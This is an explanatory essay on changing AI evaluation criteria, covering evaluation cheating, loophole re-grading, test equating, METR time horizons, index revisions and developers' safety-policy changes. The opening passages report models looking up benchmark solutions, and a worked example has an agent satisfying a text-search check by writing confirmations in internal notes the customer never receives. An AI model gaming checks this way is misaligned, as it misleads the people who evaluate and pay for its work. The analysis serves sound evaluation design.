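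CAISI's instructions were partly at fault. On one benchmark, it had never told models not to look up solutions. On another, it had forbidden them to look up any information about a software flaw beyond what they were given, although it thought they should be free to inspect the program's source code, as a human researcher would. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the new wording, which allows models to read the source code but not to look up published analyses of the flaw. CAISI also added a warning that reaching the required result by some other route would count as a failure. It decided to run its coding evaluations offline but keep limited internet access for cybersecurity evaluations, because models had legitimate uses for it.

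CAISI argues that a measurement's validity depends on whether a run violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model meant to cheat or broke a written rule. A loophole also makes comparisons unfair, because it penalises models that stick to the spirit of the task. This standard is right for measuring what an agent can do. But a vendor's fee also depends on what the vendor was told in advance, and a run that is worthless as evidence of skill can still comply with all of it.

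### What each kind of fault justifies

| What staff find | Runs already completed | Later runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grading error: the check gives a verdict that contradicts the announced criterion | Re-grade all of them, passes as well as failures | Use the repaired check |
| Loophole: the agent satisfies the check without doing what the check was meant to test | Re-grade if the announced criterion already excluded the shortcut; otherwise keep the score and report how many runs used it | Close the loophole at once |
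| Missing criterion: something important that no announced criterion covers | Keep the score and describe the problem alongside it | Add the criterion from an announced date, with time to adapt |
| Changed preference: the retailer now wants something different | Keep the score | Usually wait for the next period |

If the retailer's preference has changed, it may not be able to wait until the period ends to change the criteria. If it gives the agent new instructions in the middle of a period, as it did with exchanges, the grading has to match them from that day.

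People will disagree about which row a case belongs in, because only the first two can change a past score. One way to decide is to show the announced criterion and the disputed run to two people who don't know the scores, and ask each whether the run meets the criterion. If they disagree, the criterion was vague, and the vendor should get the benefit of the doubt for past runs because the retailer wrote it. Courts often treat ambiguous contracts similarly, interpreting them against the party that drafted them.

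### Stopping an agent without rescoring its period

Suppose that in week six the refund agent shows one customer's address to another. None of the eight checks covers privacy. The retailer should stop the agent that afternoon, even if its score hasn't dropped.

The score measures how well the agent met the announced criteria in the weeks it has worked. The retailer should decide separately whether to run the agent tomorrow, taking into account everything it knows. It can leave a score of 88% on the record, pay the fee for the completed weeks and still refuse to switch the agent back on. The contract should specify in advance who bears the cost of the idle weeks.

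If the retailer instead added a privacy check and applied it from week one, it would have a failing score to justify its decision, but the vendor would have had no more notice of the check than of the question about returned products.

The vendor can be held to account in other ways, even if leaving the score alone lets it collect a full fee for a dangerous agent. It may owe compensation for the leak under the contract's other terms or under data protection law, and it may lose the contract.

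### Hindsight and outcome bias

After an accident, the missing criterion tends to look obvious because of hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who knew the outcome judged it more likely than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

Knowing the outcome also affects judgements of blame. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants had to decide whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. Three quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Others judged the same decision after learning that a flood had happened, and most found the city negligent. A retailer deciding whether its vendor "should have known" about the address leak is in the same position as the second group.

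Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated a doctor's decision to operate as better if the patient survived, even though the risk known beforehand was the same. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in 50 runs and one refund goes to a thief. A retailer that looked only at results would fault just that run, but the agent acted wrongly in all 50, so the retailer should want criteria that count every one as a failure.

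An accident can inform people's judgment as well as bias it. The leak is evidence that such leaks are more likely than the retailer had thought, so it is a good reason to add a privacy criterion for future work, but not to mark down past work, because the vendor didn't have that evidence at the time. Reviewers can reduce the bias by reading the runs before they learn the results. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the engineers formed their own view of each task before using the software's analysis of it.

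### An amendment procedure

An amendment is a dated, reasoned and published change to a frozen evaluation. The two companies could agree on the following steps when they sign the freeze record:

1. Whoever proposes the change writes down the grounds before anyone calculates its effect on the scores. The note quotes the announced criterion, describes the fault, says which row of the table it belongs in and attaches some of the runs that show it.
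2. The proposer states which results they had already seen, which agent was ahead and how the fault came to light.
3. If the change affects past runs, the retailer applies it to every agent and to every run that the fault could have touched, and accepts the result.
4. The retailer publishes the score under both versions, with the number of verdicts that changed in each direction, and keeps the original on the record.

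The retailer sees scores every week, so it can rarely propose a change without knowing the current results. But it can propose the change before calculating how it would affect them. The proposer then has to commit to an argument before learning which agent it helps, which limits the discretion that makes late changes suspect. Publishing scores under both the original and revised criteria limits that discretion further, because a manager who prefers agent A can't hide that A was losing under the original version.

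The parties should also agree on how large a fault must be to justify an amendment, for example one that affects more than 1% of runs. This threshold should apply whether or not the correction would change the verdict.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, keeps a public log of this kind. In the 6 March 2026 entry in *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch describes a change to the tools that some models receive, gives the new version number and says it doesn't expect the change to affect existing scores. Such an expectation can be wrong, as the re-grading command that misread four τ²-bench files shows, so the retailer should re-grade a sample of old runs even after a change that looks harmless.

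### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medical researchers register a protocol before a trial starts, naming its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. They may amend the protocol later, with a date and reasons. But ICH E9, an international guideline on trial statistics from 1998, says that redefining the primary outcome is almost always unacceptable after unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. Changes normally need approval first, but investigators may depart from the protocol immediately to protect patients from a hazard and seek approval afterwards.

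Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the registered ones without saying so. A researcher who measures twenty things and reports the three that improved can make a useless drug look effective. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added more than five undeclared outcomes per trial. COMPare wrote correction letters about discrepancies in 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and some editors disputed the project's assessments.

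All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that require authors to declare such changes. A written procedure therefore isn't enough, so the retailer should have somebody compare its final report with the freeze record line by line. COMPare did not object to changes that authors had declared, and the amendment procedure likewise permits them.

Medical researchers have an advantage over the retailer because, in a blinded trial, they can amend the protocol without knowing which treatment is ahead.

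### A loophole found in week six

Suppose the retailer runs a twelve-week contest between two vendors' agents, A and B. Each handles the same forty requests a week, and the pass mark is 408 of 480 runs (85%). One announced criterion is that the agent must send the customer a confirmation. The grading code checks this by searching the transcript for confirmation text.

In week six, an employee reading the weekly sample of transcripts notices that A sometimes writes the confirmation in an internal note, which the customer never receives. A has passed 212 of its 240 runs so far, and B has passed 204.

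This shortcut is a loophole that the announced criterion already excludes, because it requires the agent to send the message. The employee proposes checking the order system's log of outgoing mail instead. The note records that A was eight runs ahead and that the employee was reading a random sample, not looking for faults in A. The retailer re-grades all 480 stored runs only after both vendors have commented on the proposal.

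A loses 30 passes because the log contains no message to the customer. It gains two because it had sent a confirmation in wording that the text search missed. B loses four passes and gains six for the same reasons. The retailer tells both vendors what it found and grades the remaining weeks under both versions.

| | A, original check | A, amended check | B, original check | B, amended check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
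| Weeks 1–6 | 212 | 184 | 204 | 206 |
| Weeks 7–12 | 215 | 214 | 206 | 207 |
| Total of 480 | 427 (89.0%) | 398 (82.9%) | 410 (85.4%) | 413 (86.0%) |

A wins under the original check, but under the amended one it loses and misses the pass mark. The amended score should decide the fee, because A's vendor knew from the start that customers had to receive a confirmation. The fee shouldn't depend on whether the vendor intended to exploit the text search, though a retailer considering another contract would care a great deal about that.

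If the announced criterion had only required the transcript to contain a confirmation, the new check would have applied from week seven, and A would have won with 426 passes (88.8%). Because the result depends on the wording of one criterion, the retailer should describe what the customer is to receive, not what the transcript should contain. Discarding the 30 disputed runs would also have favoured A, giving it 184 passes out of 210 (87.6%) for the first six weeks, even though it had not done the job in those 30.

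The retailer still has to choose which agent to keep. A's vendor repaired the fault in week six, and A's pass rate under the amended check rose from 77% in the first half to 89% in the second. The overall rate of 82.9% is a fair basis for the fee, but the last six weeks are better evidence of how A would perform if the retailer kept it. In those weeks A passed seven more runs than B, a difference that chance could easily produce.

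## How can results be compared across a change of criteria?

Suppose that after a year the retailer replaces two of the refund agent's eight checks. The agent passed 88% of its runs in the last quarter under the old criteria and 84% in the first quarter under the new ones. The retailer can't tell from these two percentages alone whether the agent got worse or the new criteria are harder.

Examination boards have the same problem because they can't reuse last year's questions. They use test equating, a family of methods for converting scores on one form of a test into scores on another, so that it makes no difference to candidates which form they take. Equating requires both forms to measure the same thing about equally well. The retailer can use some of these methods, but it can try something simpler first because it stores transcripts.

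### Re-grading stored runs

The easiest method is to apply the new checks to last quarter's transcripts. If 80% of those runs pass, compared with 84% this quarter, the agent has improved by four points, even though its published score fell from 88% to 84%.

Re-grading assumes that the stored runs contain everything the new checks need, and that the agent would have behaved the same way under the new criteria. The second assumption is often false, as it was for the question about returned products, so the 80% may understate what the agent could have done. Re-grading also doesn't work for new tasks, tools or simulated customers, because the agent would have taken different steps. The software can also go wrong, as it did when it misread four τ²-bench files.

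A change of grader is the easiest case. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models on an index of several benchmarks, replaced the three models that graded three of those benchmarks with a single newer one. It also updated a fourth benchmark, then moved all its published scores to the new version of the index, 4.1.1. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Adjusting the old scores by the typical change would have given that model the wrong score.

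### Running both versions in parallel

The retailer could instead use both sets of criteria for a few weeks. Suppose it grades the same 160 runs under each. The agent passes 141 runs under the old criteria and 133 under the new ones. Of these, 12 pass only under the old criteria and 4 pass only under the new. The new criteria lower the score by 8 runs, or 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If the retailer had used different requests for each version, the margin would have been about 8 points.

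A month's overlap therefore gives only a rough conversion, which applies to one agent at one time. If the vendor needs three weeks to adapt to new criteria, an overlap that starts on the day of the announcement will make the criteria look harder than they turn out to be.

Parallel running is most useful where re-grading is impossible. If the new version has different tools or instructions, the retailer can run the agent on each request in both setups. But it has to do this while the old setup still works and the old agent is still available.

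### Common items and the reading anomaly of 1986

If the retailer had no overlap, it could compare the agent on the six checks that both versions share. Suppose 91% of last quarter's runs passed all six, and 93% of this quarter's did. The agent gained two points on the shared checks while its overall score fell by four, so the new criteria seem about six points harder. Last quarter's agent would then score 82% under the new criteria, but re-grading gave it 80%. The estimates differ because the shared checks give no information about the two checks that the retailer replaced.

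The method assumes that the common items are a fair sample of the whole test and work the same way in both versions. The second assumption can easily fail, as it did in 1986 for the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what schoolchildren know. Its reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds had dropped implausibly far in two years. The assessment had reused many questions from 1984 but changed their order, the booklets around them and the time pupils had to answer.

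Albert Beaton and Rebecca Zwick investigated the drop. In 1988 the assessment program gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to randomly equivalent groups of pupils, in effect running both versions in parallel. Much of the decline came from changes in the test rather than in the pupils. Beaton and Zwick advised keeping the measure the same when measuring change.

The same thing could happen to the retailer even if it didn't change the wording of its six common checks. Its judge is given all the rubric criteria in one prompt, so adding a criterion may change the judge's verdicts on the others. The retailer can test for this by having the judge score the anchor transcripts with the old prompt and the new one.

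### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT), developed for human tests, estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test-taker from the full table of passes and failures. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ passes an item of difficulty β with probability

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent whose ability equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 73% of the time. The probability of passing depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 0.5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) explains that this is why difficulties estimated from two suitable groups of test-takers are comparable up to a constant shift.

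Items that appear in both versions show how far the scale has shifted. Suppose three items had difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 under the old version and −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 under the new one. The items are the same, so the zero of the scale must have moved by 0.5. An agent with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale would therefore have had 1.0 on the old one. If the third item had instead come out at −2, it might have become easier because newer models saw its answer in training, and the evaluator should leave it out when calculating the shift.

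*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a fuller model in which items also differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Two versions fitted separately can then differ in the length of a unit as well as the position of zero, so the link needs two constants:

ability on the old scale = A × ability on the new scale + B

*Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) chooses A and B so that the common items behave as similarly as possible on both scales, giving more weight to items with more responses. It also carries the uncertainty in A and B through to the final comparison. Evaluators who treat the conversion as exact will be too confident about any change they find.

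### Extending a benchmark with fixed item parameters

An evaluator could avoid linking by refitting the whole measurement model, with all items and all test-takers, whenever the benchmark changes. *Growing Pains* (Habba et al., 2026) argues against this because refitting takes more computation as the number of models and the size of the benchmark grow, and because each refit shifts the scale, so earlier ability estimates are no longer comparable. A model with a published ability estimate of 1.2 in spring might be listed at 1.0 in autumn without being run again.

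Their alternative, fixed-parameter calibration, comes from human testing. The evaluator keeps the old items' parameters as first estimated, uses them to place new models on the old scale, and estimates parameters only for the new items. For example, if agents with an ability of 1 pass a new item 27% of the time, its difficulty under the Rasch model is 2. Future agents can take the new item and receive a score on the original scale. Habba and colleagues use a version with several abilities per model, since a benchmark may draw on more than one skill.

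The quality of the scale depends on the items that anchor it. If an agent passes all of them, they cannot show the upper limit of its ability. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* extends the scale upwards by searching for new items that such an agent passes about half the time. Errors can also accumulate, because each batch of new items depends on abilities estimated from earlier batches.

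Some items are easier for one developer's models than for equally able models from another. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looks for these items by estimating every item's bias, selecting the least biased items as a reference, and repeating the estimate against that reference, three times in all. The paper uses this method to check close rankings, but evaluators could also use it to screen linking items.

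Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. A school test may have thousands of pupils, while a benchmark may have a few dozen models, many of them closely related. The retailer has one agent, or two in a contest, which is far too few to estimate the difficulty of any test item. Item response theory therefore suits public benchmarks and perhaps large vendors, but not a single contract.

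### One overlapping model: the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis changed its index twice within a week in September 2026. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the best models had reached the ceiling, and added two tests of professional work. It had held back updates to keep the index stable through several major launches. In version 4.3, it moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, and replaced a banking test with one on business workflows.

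GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. An older model's score of 40 on version 4.1.1 could be converted to version 4.3 by subtracting the 8 points Astra lost, which gives 32, or by multiplying by 53/61, the fraction of its score Astra kept, which gives 34.8. Both rules fit Astra's scores exactly, and Astra is the only model scored on both versions, so there is no way to tell from these scores which rule is right.

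A second model makes matters worse:

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had the same score under the old criteria, but Sol scored six points lower than Astra under the new ones. If Sol is the overlapping model used to convert scores, the old score of 40 becomes 26 when we subtract Sol's 14-point drop, or 30.8 when we multiply by the ratio of Sol's new score to its old one.

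A model's score also depends on its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before answering, so the settings have to match. All the version 4.3 scores in the table are for maximum effort. The version 4.1.1 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which gives each model's best result at any effort level. For the three models other than Astra, these match the maximum-effort scores that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 1 September. OpenAI doesn't say which effort level produced Astra's best score, but its score at maximum effort can't have been higher. Astra therefore lost 8 points or fewer at maximum effort, and the contrast with Sol still holds.

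The gap between Astra and Sol grew from 0.3 points on version 4.1.1 to 4 on version 4.2 and 6 on version 4.3, although neither model changed. Astra leads Sol by 19 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which makes up 10% of the index and so accounts for 1.9 of those 6 points. The new index includes tests that favor Astra's strengths. These tests may well be closer to real work, as Artificial Analysis says, but then version 4.3 measures something slightly different from the earlier versions, and no formula can convert scores between them. Astra also overtook Opus 5, and rescaling can't repair a change of order, just as it couldn't when replacement judges reordered research proposals.

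The four models also scored between 61 and 66 on the old version, so their results are of little use for predicting how a model that scored 40 would do on the new one. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of evidence about AI progress, recommends choosing in advance which systems to run on both versions, and drawing them from the whole range of old scores and from several model families. If the old model is still available, running it on the new version is better than converting its score.

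### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

METR made a more carefully documented change in January 2026, when it revised the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, taking the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops.

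Because the tasks and the software changed together, METR ran some models on combinations of old and new. For OpenAI's o3, the estimated time horizons in minutes were:

| | Vivaria (old software) | Inspect (new software) |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

METR tested five models on the old tasks and three on the new ones, using both the old and new software, and concluded that the software explained relatively little of the overall change. For o3, changing the software lowered the horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks, though the margins of error are much larger than that, and made almost no difference on the new tasks. Changing the tasks while keeping the old software raised o3's horizon by 22 minutes.

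METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out models that were no longer available, would have needed substantial changes to the agent software, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. Two of the 14 ran on the new tasks with the old software, because METR tested them before their provider retired them.

Most of the new values were within the old margins of error, but some rose and others fell. Two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* fitted a line to the logarithms of the old and new values for seven systems. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a twofold difference in horizon between two models on the old version became about a 2.3-fold difference on the new one. A fixed percentage adjustment would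 not have converted the old scores to the new ones.

This affected METR's best-known finding, how fast the horizon grows. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, although the two figures use slightly different sets of models. For the whole period since 2019, the estimate stayed at 196 days, but METR had to join the old estimates for the earliest models to the new estimates for later ones to make that comparison. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating.

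### The correction in March

METR then found a mistake in its calculations. For each model, it fits a curve that gives the probability of completing a task that takes a person time t:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(log h − log t))

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This closely resembles an IRT model, except that a task's difficulty is measured by how long it takes people. METR's software had also been penalising large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. This tended to raise the estimated horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones (METR, 2026).

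METR corrected the error on 3 March by refitting the curves to results it already had, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. All the January values above predate the correction. Since the error inflated estimates for strong models and lowered them for weak ones, it probably also made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

The same post shows how sensitive scores become near the limit of what a test can measure. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, but leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better, because the fitted curve became steeper. If a link between old and new results relies on a statistical model, the model's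 quirks affect the comparison, especially for the strongest systems.

### Comparing human ratings over time

Zhang and colleagues wanted to find out whether an AI system's ideas had really improved between two rounds of rating. To control for changes in the raters' standards, they had 63 researchers rate the same idea in both rounds. After the first round, they tuned the system's evaluator to match the researchers' ratings and used it to pick six ideas for each person from the same pool of 100.

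The researchers rated the second set of AI ideas 0.29 points higher than the first, on a scale from 0 to 10, but their ratings of the control idea also rose, by 0.44 points. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each researcher's change in rating for the control idea from their change for the AI ideas. After this adjustment, ratings of the AI ideas fell by 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

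They conclude that the gains were transient, but the result doesn't support a claim that strong, because the interval still includes a gain larger than the original 0.29. If the control ratings rose by chance, the correction subtracted noise. The correction also assumes that people's standards moved equally for the AI-generated ideas and for the human-written control, which came from a published paper. Nearly half the AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which left less room for improvement to show. Among the ideas that appeared in only one round, the correction reduced the gain from 0.57 to 0.12. The study does show that the raw gain was not good evidence of improvement.

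Each researcher had only one control idea, which is the same weakness as having only one overlapping model. If the errors were independent, four controls per person would have halved the noise from the controls. The retailer has each rater relabel twenty anchor transcripts a month, so it could correct for a change in raters' strictness much more precisely, provided the anchors resemble the runs being scored.

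### When to end the old series

Sometimes the retailer should stop connecting the old scores to the new ones, most clearly when the evaluation has changed what it measures. MMLU-Pro, the successor to the widely used multiple-choice test MMLU, has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* treats a link between the two as a stress test, not as a comparison of two forms of one test. If the retailer switched from scoring refunds to scoring how many customers accept an exchange, joining the two sets of scores on one chart would be equally misleading.

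A series should also end when it can no longer show improvement. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An evaluator can add harder tasks, but if the best agents pass nearly everything in the old version, testing them on both versions gives little evidence of how their scores would convert.

The third reason is uncertainty. After a month of parallel running, the retailer estimated the effect of the new criteria at 5 points, give or take 5. That is too imprecise a conversion if the retailer wants to detect changes of 3 points, and the comparison may not be worth the effort of collecting more overlapping data.

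The retailer can keep the old scores on the chart after it ends a series. It should publish a last score under the old criteria, start a new line with its own version number, and leave a visible gap between the two. If a long record matters enough, continuing both series can be worthwhile. After the 1986 anomaly, the National Assessment of Educational Progress continued a separate long-term assessment with largely unchanged materials alongside a main one that it could update.

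If the new criteria lower scores by about 5 points, the old pass mark of 85% is equivalent to about 80%, but the equivalent could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. The vendor's fee can depend on that difference, so the two companies should negotiate a new pass mark before the next period begins, with both having access to the overlap results.

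## Who may change the criteria when the judged party writes them?

In the refund example, the retailer writes the criteria and judges the vendor by them, so the vendor worries that the retailer will make them stricter after seeing the results. With AI developers' safety policies, the judged party writes the criteria. A developer decides which capabilities would make its own models dangerous, which safeguards it would then need, and whether a model has reached that point. Outsiders worry that the developer will loosen the criteria just as a model is about to be held to them.

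### How developers set thresholds for their own models

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI. The early versions of Anthropic's policy were built on if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

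Anthropic called these safeguards AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Some of them, such as software that blocks dangerous requests, make a deployed model harder to misuse. Others protect the model's weights from theft, because a thief could run the model without the blocking software. As Anthropic describes the policy, the company also had to apply the stricter safeguards if it had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold.

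For a voluntary safety policy, the forum in Bovens's sense is mainly the company's board, its staff and the public, and the main consequence of a breach is a damaged reputation.

Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had led to rushed evaluations. That reason is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But Anthropic also judged its own delay harmless and wrote its own new deadline.

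### Eight days in May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic issued version 2.2 of the policy, describing it on its update page as "a minor revision" to a footnote. The footnote listed attackers that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. According to the changelog reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" explicitly. The new version excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 protections for it.

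The changelog gives a reason for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security. The weapons threshold concerned many people getting access to an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around the blocking software, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The other threshold concerned models that could do a junior AI researcher's work. The main danger with those was that the model itself would sabotage the company, which it could do without being stolen.

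Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected on 23 May in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2024), a thread of short posts, where he doubted that the change was minor. As he read it, the security no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". The policy didn't explain this phrase, and he guessed that it might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups often hack an employee and use that person's access, so a company that can't stop its own employees may not be able to stop outsiders either.

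Greenblatt also disputed the reasons, arguing that thieves might want a model for other purposes and then let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been in breach of its policy before it changed the footnote, if its security met the new standard but not the old one. He also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep, or it may have found a gap in a late security assessment and covered it until the policy changed. It may also have decided only after 14 May that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, though he hoped not, since that would have left about a week before release.

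The announcement does not resolve this. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 and was applying the protections as a precaution. But as Anthropic described its policy, that uncertainty could be enough to make the protections compulsory. It also listed defences against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things it would continue to improve. This is consistent with Greenblatt's suspicion, but equally consistent with Anthropic having considered insiders a lower priority, as it said in the changelog.

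To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, how many employees the new wording excluded, and what security the company had in place on 13 May. Neither the changelog nor the announcement includes any of this information.

Replying to Greenblatt in the thread, Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that late changes can be justified, because a company may learn more about a risk as the decision approaches and fairly conclude that a lower bar is enough. He admitted that outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from biased judgement, and suggested that voluntary policies are useful mainly for showing how a company currently thinks. Greenblatt answered that people need time to comment on a policy and press for a better one before the company applies it. Cotton-Barratt was sympathetic, and proposed that companies specify a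 period for public comment, even a short one.

Cotton-Barratt's defence is reasonable in general, since people discover some of their criteria as they go. But it doesn't fit this change well, because neither reason in the changelog mentions anything Anthropic had recently learned.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic made a much larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It had described earlier versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0 dropped this language but kept the ASL-3 protections. It moved stronger security against state-level thieves into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

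The new version added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report, due every three to six months. The report assesses the overall risk from the company's models and explains why the company is continuing to develop them.

Anthropic (2026) explained in a post that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't strong evidence of high risk either. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it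 could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first, then became more positive. They pointed out that Anthropic's promise to pause was always weaker than it sounded. The 2023 version allowed exceptions in an extreme emergency, and the second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would weaken their commitments without adding new reports. Anthropic would also continue to set its own goals and judge its own progress.

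Another reason given for the change resembles the ratchet effect. Reaching a threshold could require burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Less demanding requirements should make a developer more willing to admit reaching a threshold, but the admission then does less to protect people.

### A threshold for automated research

Until February 2026, one of the policy's thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher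 one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the company had again changed a threshold as a model approached it.

The company then revised the higher threshold. In April it specified that the pace of AI progress had to double, not just researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (a combination of computing power and efficiency), a year at double the pace brings a gain of about 81-fold. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of self-reinforcing acceleration. The explanation is coherent, but Anthropic resolved the question in a way that makes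 the threshold harder to meet.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after that revision, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article written with a bot, reports that METR used Anthropic's private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

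A broader METR assessment put the speed-up at about two, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of two. Because the interval includes values well below and above that threshold, the conclusion depends heavily on who makes the judgement.

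According to Zinner, Anthropic stated on 10 November in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The revisions therefore didn't prevent the company from declaring it. Anthropic had already made the declaration less burdensome, which fits the incentive argument. But this is a single case with other possible explanations. METR had published its findings five days earlier, and companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

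### Who approves a change at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic promises to publish a new version "prior to or on" the date it takes effect and to record the differences. The policy therefore allows Anthropic to weaken a safeguard without advance notice.

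OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. Under the version of April 2025, an internal advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight by a committee of the board. That version also sets conditions for one kind of weakening. If a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own only if it:

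- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened;
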